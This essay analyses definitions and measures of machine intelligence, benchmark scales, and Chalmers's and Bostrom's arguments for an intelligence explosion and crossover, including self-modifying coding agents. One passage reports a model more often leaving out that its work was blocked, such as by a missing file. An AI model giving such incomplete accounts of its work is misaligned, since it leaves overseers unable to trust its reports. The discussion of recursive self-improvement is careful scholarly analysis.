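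Under the ten-point maximum, strength beyond the human level earns nothing. If the same rule applied to the system that scores 4, 1.5 and 0.1, the first two scores would count as 1 each and the arithmetic mean would fall from 1.87 to 0.7. The mean could reach 1 only when the weakest ability did. With this limit, all the averaging rules give 1 at the same point, though their scores before that point still differ. A system must therefore match people across the whole profile to meet the definition. This is why *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of artificial general intelligence, finds that the systems of 2025 fail this one. The definition does give a usable date, but it is the date when the last ability reaches the human level, and by then the machine may already be far ahead of us in others.

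### Straight lines and exponentials

The example of the three abilities assumed that "0.1 times the human level" means something. It would for height, but it may not for most mental abilities, as Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). Test scores can rank people by ability without measuring how much better one is than another. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50 per cent better.

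The three ARC-AGI tests show how much the gap between two models' scores can vary. They consist of puzzles meant to be new to whoever takes them. According to the *Results* page of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on the first test, 81.7 on the second and 2.55 on the third. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5, 95.8 and 100. Its lead was 2 points on the first test, about 14 on the second and about 97 on the third.

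The same difficulty affects the two best-known graphs of AI progress. One shows a capability index, which rises in roughly a straight line. The other shows METR's time horizon, which rises exponentially. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Lewis calls the graphs essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), whose scale was the forerunner of the index, found that each extra unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about forty. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, which appears as steady growth on the first graph and as a more than sevenfold increase each year on the second.

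Taking logarithms turns an exponential curve into a straight line, but the logarithm of a hyperbolic curve such as 1/(1 − t) still goes to infinity at t = 1. A scale with a ceiling removes the infinity. If X is 1/(1 − t), then X/(1 + X) is 1/(2 − t), which rises gradually from one half at t = 0 to its ceiling of 1 at t = 1. Test scores also have a ceiling, so percentages might rise only gradually during runaway growth.

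Lewis thinks that using minutes of task length as units of ability leads to odd results. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and the next version, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but measured in doublings it was about 1.3, one of many similar steps. He suspects that the exponential trend comes from METR's use of human completion times, which rise steeply as a task gets harder for the person doing it. A question that takes a doctoral student an afternoon might take a beginner weeks with the textbooks. A machine whose ability grew steadily would then have an exponentially growing time horizon. Lewis doesn't claim that ability really does grow in a straight line, because he thinks no existing measure has intervals of a known size.

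The lack of a way to measure intelligence affects sceptics as much as enthusiasts. Kelly reported asking Kurzweil for evidence that AI was growing exponentially. Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation, so levels arrive at a steady rate. Kelly took this as nearly the opposite of an explosion. But whether that steady rate is slow progress depends on how much each level is worth, which neither of them had a way to measure.

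Changing the scale used to measure a single ability can change the shape of a machine's progress curve, but not the date on which the machine overtakes people, because any sensible change of scale preserves the order of scores. "Accelerating" and "slowing down" therefore mean little until somebody chooses the units. When several abilities are combined into one score, changing their scales can also change the date on which the machine's score overtakes the human one. Taking the geometric mean amounts to averaging the logarithms of the scores, so the arithmetic and geometric results for the three-ability system differ only by a choice of scale. An intelligence explosion is therefore easier to discuss in units that have a meaning of their own, such as the years it takes to make a given set of discoveries or the cost of making them.

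### The models of 2026

Current models are uneven in much the way Schneider describes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test that very few people could attempt, and helped to solve long-standing open problems. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, it scored 72.6 per cent and took about forty minutes per task. These percentages alone do not show that the model is uneven, since one test may be harder than the other. Its profile looks strange only in comparison with that of people, because hardly anyone can do research mathematics but a great many people earn their living by operating office software.

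GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, has a more ordinary weakness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two of the company's tests, the model was more likely than its predecessor to leave out that something had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Most new employees would mention the missing file. Added instructions substantially reduce these omissions. They could be described as a gap in ability or a lack of candour, and anyone compiling a profile of the model has to decide which before deciding whether to count them.

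Even on a single ability, a model can get two different scores. The third ARC-AGI test places a system in an interactive environment without telling it the rules or the goal. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard one. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also reported this gap of about thirty points, which comes from the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes the harness as the software around a model, which determines which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests.

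*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's analysis of the earlier model, describes the two versions of the harness. The model scored 62.7 per cent with one and 99.9 per cent with the other. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize also found that, on 96 per cent of the levels, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested.

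OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued over this in August, when an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent on the official setup of the time, which discarded its reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that a benchmark always measures the surrounding technology as well as the model. ARC Prize answered that only a standard setup allows fair comparisons. Comparing different companies' models does require equal conditions. But the best available setup makes more sense for judging whether machines have caught up with people, since it is the one people will use, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would do badly too. Machines had nearly mastered the test on the best setup in September 2026, but were still some way from doing so on the standard one in November.

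In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims made for AI, called the model impressive and cited reports that it was a genuine advance. But he denied that success at ARC-AGI proves general intelligence, and he suspected that the model would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and do best where answers can be checked. OpenAI, by contrast, declared that the era of artificial general intelligence had arrived. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how reliable the model's skills are, and partly about which abilities should count toward general intelligence.

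Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a bizarre mistake does not show that a system lacks intelligence. Researchers can make an image classifier completely mislabel a picture by altering it in ways no person would notice, but optical illusions also fool people, and nobody concludes from them that people lack intelligence. They also argue that a high score on an IQ test is weak evidence of a machine's wider abilities. If the test works for people, it does so because the skills it measures tend to go with other skills in humans, which may not be true of machines.

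### What benchmarks have in common

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which would not happen if their abilities were independent of one another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models that have taken them. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, compared with 0.79 within a category.

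Ho and colleagues used this regularity to build their single scale. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and supposed that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. With α at 1, a model one unit below the difficulty should score about 27 per cent, and one two units above it about 88. A computer then adjusted all the values together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The method can still compare two models that have no test in common, provided that other models link the tests they took.

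The fit is good for such a simple formula. The predictions accounted for an average of 71 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues also compared capability with a measure from outside the benchmark scores, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and found a high correlation, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit).

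Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that reducing intelligence to one scale loses a lot of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. Among AI models, the correlations are fairly strong, which is a problem for the view that a single number for machine ability must be useless.

The correlations are strong partly because the data include both old and new models. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged four to fourteen because older children have larger feet and know more words.

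A common factor also has more than one possible explanation. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for the combinations of benchmarks that best account for the differences between models. One general factor captured about half of the variation. A second, much weaker factor correlated with strength at long tasks on a computer and weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham named it "Claudiness" because the models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. He then described two possible worlds that could produce the general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance at everything, so a developer who raises it improves a model across the board. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers invest in improving each one. Benchmark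 scores look roughly the same in both worlds, though Burnham took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one.

In a deep world, abilities rise together, so the dates on which machines pass people at various tasks should be closer together, other things being equal. In a contingent world, those dates depend on which abilities developers choose to fund. A company that wanted machines to do AI research could get that ability early while other abilities lagged far behind.

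Studies disagree on how many factors underlie the abilities of language models. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to the narrow range of tests, and adds that psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough set for people.

The scale of Ho and colleagues has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its steepness to 1. GPT-5 scored about 2.7 on this scale, and it scores 150 on the Epoch AI index that grew out of the work and now combines 41 benchmarks. The distances between models depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same basic shape. Lewis suggests that this assumption could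 even produce false changes in the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues found that progress almost doubled in speed after April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. At about that time, developers turned to models that reason step by step, and test designers published many new benchmarks that reward reasoning. The acceleration may be real, or the scale may have shifted to favour what the new models do best. Lewis says his evidence is far from conclusive.

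This scale includes only AI models and benchmarks, so it has no mark for the human level, which is its most important limit for the question of a crossing point. To add one, people would have to take the same tests, and their results would not follow the same pattern. Lewis explains that a common factor appears among people because human brains are broadly alike, and among language models for the same reason, but the two factors are only loosely related. Humans, for example, have much better eyesight than bats but much worse sonar. A single scale therefore works reasonably well for comparing models with each other but much less well for comparing them with people, as a crossing point requires.

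### Is a human-centred measure good enough?

One could respond by choosing a measure of intelligence that suits human purposes and admitting that it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed the problem in *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), a commentary on Chalmers's paper about the singularity. As Chalmers summarised the objection, any measure of intelligence that people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something we care about, so it would matter enormously if machines were going to far surpass us on it. He added that his argument might also succeed with a less human-centred measure.

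The reply deals well with the charge that the human standard is unprincipled. People can reasonably ask when machines will be better at things people value, such as curing diseases or winning wars, without first proving that these define intelligence. The reply is less effective against the charge of vagueness, because we value many things and machines will surpass us at them on different dates. A patient waiting for a new drug and a translator worried about her job are concerned with different crossover points, and neither needs an overall score. Chalmers doesn't need one either, because his argument can use any ability that helps in designing better machines.

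## An explosion argument that needs no measure of intelligence

Chalmers gives two versions of his argument for an intelligence explosion. The first assumes that one measure of intelligence applies to every system, human or artificial. The second replaces intelligence with a narrower ability and can start from a machine well below the human level.

### From AI to AI++

The first version uses three labels. "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as the average person, and "AI+" a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" means superintelligence, which Chalmers places at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. The argument has three premises:

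1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

If all three premises are true, there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them.

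The main argument for the equivalence premise is based on brain emulation. The brain appears to be a machine, people will probably learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and such a simulation would count as AI. A second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it faster. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers gave the second argument a lesser role, partly because of a selection effect. Only a species that has evolved intelligence can ask how hard it is to evolve, so our existence is weak evidence that it is easy.

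The extension premise relies on "extendible" methods of making intelligent systems, meaning methods that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Reproduction is not obviously extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so Chalmers expects AI made in those ways to lead to AI+.

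The explosion comes in the amplification premise. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its creator, and δ (delta) the difference in intelligence between them. AI₁ builds AI₂, AI₂ builds AI₃, and so on, with each system at least δ more intelligent than its creator. Enough steps of that size lead to AI++. If there is no sharp borderline between systems that are AI+ and systems that aren't, Chalmers says, AI₁ can be any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator. The argument therefore doesn't need a date on which machines overtook people.

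The argument does assume that more intelligent systems are better designers. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

### An ability that produces more of itself

*The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) argues that the explosion argument doesn't depend on whether intelligence is a single thing, because it works with any ability that amplifies itself and correlates with other abilities of practical importance. Chalmers calls the self-amplifying ability G and an ability that people care about H. His example of G is programming ability, and H might be some kind of reasoning.

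To make this exact, suppose that G gives every system a positive number. Let G′(x) be the highest value of G that system x is able to give to a system it creates. For a programmer, G is how well she programs, and G′ is how well the best programming machine she could build would program. G is self-amplifying, starting from x, if it meets two conditions:

- G′(x) > G(x), so x can build something better than itself.
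- G strictly tracks G′ among the systems that descend from x. This means that whenever system a has more G than system b, G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

The second condition is the proportionality thesis restated for G. It is equivalent to requiring that G′/G, the factor by which a system can outdo itself, never fall as G rises.

The connection between G and H can be much weaker. G loosely tracks H if, for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system has at least that much H.

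Suppose people have a programming ability of 1 and the best machine they can build has 1.1. That machine is 1.1 times as good as its makers, so by strict tracking it can build a machine at least 1.1 times as good as the best they could build, giving an ability of at least 1.21. The next machine can reach 1.331. After n generations, G is at least 1.1ⁿ, which eventually passes any level. Because G loosely tracks H, H does too.

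Chalmers needs these conditions to hold only for some type of system, such as a family of designs, and only for long enough. If G grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. If H reaches the interesting level only when G has grown a thousandfold, that takes 73 generations.

The induction gives a number of generations but no dates. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one pass through the loop the "generation time" and thinks forecasters have neglected it. If every generation takes a year, the hundredfold gain takes 49 years. If the first takes a year and each later one is 1.1 times as fast as the one before, all 49 take just under eleven years. Chalmers gets his "soon after" by adding the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our brains.

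The timing matters because slow growth in intelligence is nothing new. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to be significant, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers answered that scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add only 90 points in three centuries. He doubted that cultural development could produce a gap like the one between mouse and human in that time either.

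### Starting below the human level

As written, the induction starts with humans. But Chalmers allows that, at least in theory, it could start with a much less intelligent system, if that system could improve itself or design a better one and its successors could do the same.

Suppose a machine has a tenth of human programming ability and can build one that is 1.1 times as good as itself. If the factor holds, the twenty-fifth generation is the first to exceed the human level, at 1.08 times human ability, and by the forty-ninth the machines are more than ten times as good as people. The process doesn't change when the machines overtake people at programming, because that generation improves by 10 per cent, like every other.

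Chalmers is cautious about whether such a machine could exist. Humans are the clearest case of a system that can amplify intelligence, and he doesn't find it obvious that anything less intelligent could do it. He mentions the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code when it can prove the change is an improvement, but nobody had built one when he wrote. Evolution might count as an indirect example, since less intelligent creatures have given rise to more intelligent ones.

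The argument still contains a threshold, because some system has to be able to build something better than itself. In his work on self-reproducing machines, John von Neumann suggested that there is a critical size below which machines can build only machines simpler than themselves, and above which they can build equally or more complex ones. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a similar threshold for AI systems that improve themselves without outside help, at the point where a system can obtain and use a sufficiently complete description of its own workings. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think that present language models fall short of this and that most attempts at autonomous self-improvement level off quickly.

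This threshold is unrelated to human parity. People are far from fully describing their own brains, yet they build AI systems. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander held that designing anything more intelligent than us would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution could take a route quite different from that of human intelligence. A machine might similarly design a different kind of successor without fully understanding itself. Self-knowledge could therefore be necessary for one kind of self-improvement but not for the loop in general.

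### Shrinking gains

Being able to build a better machine is not enough for an explosion if the gains shrink. Every case in the table starts with a 10 per cent gain, and the cases differ only in how each later gain compares with the one before it.

| Gain in each generation | Limit on the total | Generations to reach a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% and so on | None | 49 |
| 10%, 9.8%, 9.6% (each 98% of the last) | About 131 times the start | 144 |
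| 10%, 9%, 8.1% (each 90% of the last) | About 2.7 times the start | Never |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% (each half of the last) | About 1.21 times the start | Never |

The three cases are indistinguishable after the first generation. After the second, the first and third rows differ by only one percentage point, yet ability in the first row keeps growing forever, while in the third it never reaches three times its starting level. The argument therefore rests almost entirely on the proportionality thesis. The thesis need not hold perfectly, since ability in the second row falls slightly short of it and still exceeds 100 times the starting level. But a modest shortfall repeated in every generation is enough to prevent an explosion.

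Ord points out that some shrinking gains add up without limit. If the gains are 10 per cent, then a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, the total eventually passes any level. But it takes about 60 billion billion generations to reach a hundredfold gain, so the lack of a limit would matter little in practice.

In *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012), the computer scientist Drew McDermott called the argument unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition that requires each system in the series to exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount, δ. Infinitely many increases of at least that size cannot converge.

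That reply is correct but doesn't help much, because defining a step as at least δ ensures that a series of such steps never converges without ensuring that the next step exists. If AI₅ can improve on itself by only half of δ, there is by definition no AI₆, and the series ends. McDermott's objection then applies to the premise that every system in the series can produce the next. Chalmers accepts that this premise is open to question and that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it.

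McDermott's other objection was that extendible methods cannot improve without limit. His report *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012) states in its full title that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. If P = NP, computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, which most computer scientists doubt. This objection weakens Chalmers's argument less than the one about convergence, because he uses extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, which requires a small improvement, and he expects later systems to invent new methods. A machine could also far surpass people at programming without being able to solve every such problem quickly.

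Chalmers lists diminishing returns among the "structural obstacles" to an explosion and thinks they may be the most serious. The others are that intelligence may have an upper limit not far above us, and that we may be unable to build anything more intelligent than ourselves. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the limit. Designers might also get stuck with a design that every small change makes worse, but unlike evolution, they can sometimes leap to a quite different one.

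As a fallback, Chalmers argues that machines could become faster and more numerous even if the design of minds hardly improves. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He says the gap between such a being and us would be at least as large as the gap between a human and a dog. This would be an enormous change, but because it comes from speed and numbers, it doesn't support the proportionality thesis. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a 2025 paper by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, similarly separates a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

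### Being good at a task and being good at improving

Walsh considers what he calls the "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest against a singularity. He says that being able to do a task is different from being able to improve your ability to do it. A system might use machine learning to get better at understanding text or proving mathematical identities without being able to improve the learning algorithm. In 2016 he pointed out that deep learning had greatly improved speech and image recognition, but that the improvements to deep learning itself had come from people, not from better speech recognition. People also find it easier to learn a particular skill than to learn how to learn better.

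Walsh uses his distinction between doing and improving against the extension premise, quoting Chalmers's claim that if we produce AI by machine learning, "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm". But "we" refers to people, so the premise doesn't require the system to improve itself. The distinction matters more for amplification, where the machines take over the design work. Walsh also objects that learning algorithms have been slow and difficult to improve, which does bear on the extension premise.

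The version with G allows for this distinction. Speech recognition isn't self-amplifying, so it can't be G. Walsh's examples can't settle whether any other ability could be, because nobody would propose the abilities he chose. Programming is a better candidate, because code is both what a coding agent (an AI system that writes software) produces and part of the agent itself (*Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, 2026). But an agent doesn't improve itself just by fixing a bug in somebody's program. To improve itself, it has to make a lasting change to how it handles later tasks.

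In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how far this can go. They built on the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system that produced modified versions of its own code, tested them on programming problems and kept the successful ones to modify further. Both the tests and the self-modification were programming tasks, so getting better at one helped with the other. This generally isn't true outside programming, since an agent that learns to write better poetry will not necessarily be better at rewriting its own code.

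Their new system can also edit the part of itself that proposes changes. They let it improve on two tasks, reviewing research papers and designing reward functions for robots, and then moved it to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. It was better at producing good agents for this new task than it had been at the start. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes improvements, not the part that does the tasks. This supports Walsh's distinction, but it also shows that a machine can get better at making improvements and use that skill in a new field.

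The experiment is far from a demonstration of G. The underlying language models stayed fixed, so the agents could rewrite only the software around them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. Ord doubts that a fixed model could take off just by redesigning its surrounding software, but he lists examples of AI helping with the layers beneath that software. One is a more efficient method, found in 2022, for matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. Walsh's remark that deep learning had not improved itself is therefore less true than it was, although these examples don't show that the gains are proportionate.

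### One example from Turing

Chalmers briefly offers direct evidence for the proportionality thesis. He writes that relatively small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. His example is that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

The philosopher David Thorstad raises two objections to this in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The first is that the example comes from a single moment in the history of computing, whereas the thesis has to hold through many rounds of improvement. The moment was also a favourable one, because the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. The second objection is that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they were much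 less able to design intelligent systems.

Switching from intelligence to G removes that confusion, and Thorstad acknowledges that the argument could use design ability throughout. But the example then has to show that a small advantage in design ability produces a machine with a large advantage in design ability. It isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that Turing was only slightly better at designing them than the average person, who could not have designed them at all.

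I think these objections remove a reason for believing the thesis, but they don't show that it is false.

 Thorstad has separate reasons for expecting growth to slow, such as the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Chalmers reports that a teacher in one of his audiences parodied the argument, and the parody is a good test of the thesis. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at teaching. Since teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain would eventually reduce the gains. A defender of the intelligence explosion has to explain why designing machines is different. One difference is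 that a teacher has to work with the brains pupils already have, while a designer can change the hardware and the learning algorithm, which removes one cause of diminishing returns but not the others.

### Abilities that may not follow

Even if programming ability exploded, the abilities people care about might not. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. His examples of such abilities include doing science, creating weapons, bringing about world peace and being happy. He notes that most of them don't amplify themselves, so they would explode only if they were correlated with an ability that does.

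Loose tracking is a weak requirement, which makes it less useful. Suppose that scientific ability rises by one point each time programming ability grows tenfold. Programming ability then loosely tracks scientific ability, but if programming ability grows 1.1 times per generation, scientific ability takes about 2,400 generations to rise 100 points. Loose tracking fails if H has a ceiling that no amount of G can raise.

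Ord gives a reason to take this seriously for current AI. Much recent progress has come from training models on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and performance may level off on tasks where nobody has a clear way to rate the answers. Even unlimited gains in computing efficiency might therefore leave a system worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work.

Chalmers replies that G need only correlate with the ability to create systems that have H, not with H itself. A brilliant designer of machines may be no happier than anyone else but might be able to design happy machines. This reply helps when designers know what they are trying to produce and can tell whether they have succeeded. It helps less with something like wisdom, where judging success is much of the difficulty. Chalmers leaves open how strong these correlations are, though he suspects that enough abilities would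 increase with G to make an explosion interesting.

### Abilities that nobody uses

The remaining obstacles are the defeaters, which Chalmers also calls manifestation obstacles. People or machines might be able to create better systems but never do so. A disaster or a shortage of resources could stop them, governments could forbid it, or the machines might decide that creating successors was not in their interests. Chalmers thinks that if an explosion doesn't happen, the most likely reason is a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

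Treating shortages as defeaters makes the conclusion easier to accept but less informative. Someone who expects a lack of energy or money to stop the process after five generations can still agree that, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence. Chalmers admits that there is no sharp distinction between circumstances that stop a system from using an ability and circumstances in which it never had the ability. He expects there to be enough energy for many generations of AI+, but this prediction is not part of the induction.

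### The measure that remains

The version with G needs a measure of G, though not a measure of intelligence or a point of human parity, and strict tracking can hold on one scale and fail on another. The machines whose programming abilities are 1, 1.1, 1.21 and 1.331 could also be scored 1, 2, 3 and 4, which puts them in the same order. On the first scale, each machine is 1.1 times as good as the last, but on the second the factors shrink from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33, so strict tracking fails even though the machines are identical.

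Chalmers similarly says of the first version of his argument that for any measure of intelligence on which it succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence. For programming, the cost of producing a given piece of software would be a better basis for a measure than intuition.

Ord points out that whether an ability grows without limit depends less on the choice of scale. If it grows without limit on one scale, it also does so on a logarithmic version of that scale. In the example, 1.1ⁿ and the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on both rise forever. But an explosion in Good's sense must also be fast, and growth without limit could still take 60 billion billion generations. The proportionality thesis must therefore be restated as a claim about how much better each generation is in practical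 terms and how long it takes to build.

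## Crossover: when machines do most of the work of improving machines

Chalmers's argument can start from a machine far below the human level, if that machine can build something better than itself. At present, people and machines improve AI systems together, so any feedback loop has to develop within work that people run. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a threshold for this mixed process, which he calls the crossover. It is the point after which a system's improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" instead of by work that others do on it. Locating the crossover is hard because it means dividing the credit for improvements between machines and people.

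### Effort divided by difficulty

Crossover belongs to a simple model of how quickly a machine's intelligence grows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines apply to making an AI system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given gain in intelligence takes. If a team applies 12 units of effort a year and each point of intelligence takes 4 units, the system gains 3 points a year. Doubling the effort or halving the recalcitrance would raise the gain to 6 points a year.

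Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to this chapter, summarises Bostrom's estimates of recalcitrance for different ways of raising intelligence. Better public health and diet have steeply diminishing returns. Organisations are also hard to improve, since a vast effort makes the world only a couple of per cent more productive each year. For AI, recalcitrance might be very low. A machine that could read well might quickly absorb the whole internet, a project could buy much more hardware, and a nearly complete design might lack only one key insight.

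Bostrom expects optimization power, the effort that goes into improving an AI, to rise in two stages. First, AI at about the human level will attract interest and investment, so people will put more effort into improving it. After crossover, most of the effort will come from the system itself, so each gain in intelligence will add to the effort behind the next one. He concludes that going from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years, though he does not rule out decades or longer.

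Grace points out that the equation is true by definition. Some value of recalcitrance will fit any rate of progress, so the equation predicts nothing until somebody estimates recalcitrance separately. That requires a unit of intelligence, which nobody has.

### A project that makes its own inputs

To avoid ambiguities in Bostrom's wording, Grace restates crossover as the point at which "the inputs to a project are mostly its own outputs". In her example, Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster. Its employees might spend a couple of minutes a day searching, or 0.5 per cent of their working time, so the faster engine saves them 0.05 per cent of their working time. The next improvement then arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. If nothing else changed, Google would need nearly 1,400 such improvements to double its pace.

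Grace then imagines that Google also plans its employees' meals, organises their thoughts and drives their cars. If one advance made all these services 10 per cent more efficient, the employees might become almost 10 per cent more productive. Eight such advances would be enough to double the pace, and Google would reach crossover.

In this example, the feedback strengthens steadily as the company's own products support more of its work, with no jump at the halfway point. A 10 per cent improvement in the products saves 4.9 per cent of working time if they support 49 per cent of the work, and 5.1 per cent if they support 51 per cent.

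Grace's restatement is not quite equivalent to Bostrom's definition. The AI system in the earlier example does no research but earns the money to hire more researchers. That money is an output of the project, so the project could pass crossover on Grace's version once sales pay for most of its work, even though it has not done so on Bostrom's because people still make the improvements. Many ordinary companies fund their work from their own revenue, so crossover is common in business if money counts as an input.

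### The step that needs the most support

Grace sets out Bostrom's case for a quick takeoff in ten steps, adding assumptions he leaves unstated, but doesn't think it holds. According to the argument, when AI reaches the human level, recalcitrance will stay the same or fall while effort rises, so the ratio of effort to recalcitrance will be high for a while. The fifth step is that a high ratio before crossover will either produce explosive growth by itself or mean that crossover is close. After crossover, the argument continues, effort will rise with the machine's ability, recalcitrance will not grow much, and superintelligence will follow.

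Grace considers the fifth step the most controversial. For growth to explode before crossover, extra human effort would have to be enough to cause it, but many fields receive more money and talent without explosive growth. She looked at renewable energy, where funding from OECD countries rose steeply in the early 1980s, after the 1979 oil crisis. The measures of technical progress she found showed surprisingly little relationship to the funding, and some were almost straight lines. One technology is not much evidence about AI, but it is a reason not to infer faster progress from a larger budget alone.

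If crossover is close, an AI project will soon produce most of its own inputs. Hanson doubts that a single project could quickly match the world's capacity, because nearly every project gets most of its inputs from the rest of the world. A commenter on Grace's post adds that Bostrom doesn't estimate how much effort will grow or where crossover lies. Without those numbers, his reasoning doesn't distinguish AI from other technologies.

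Another comment questions the early steps. Bostrom's examples of low recalcitrance assume that a machine reaches the human level with easy gains still unused, such as reading the internet. But a machine would probably have read most of the internet while learning to read. Language models did develop this way, so that gain came before the human level.

### Passing half without a break

Crossover need not be visible in the pace of progress. For example, suppose people supply 16 units of research effort every year, while machines supply 1 unit in the first year and double their contribution each year after that.

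| Year | Human effort | Machine effort | Total | Machine share | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 18 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 67% | 67% |
| 6 | 16 | 64 | 80 | 80% | 80% |

The machines supply half of the total effort in year 4. Total effort grows by 33 per cent in the year before and 50 per cent in the year after. The growth rate was already rising, from 6 per cent at the start. The last two columns match because only the machines' part of the total grows, and it doubles each year.

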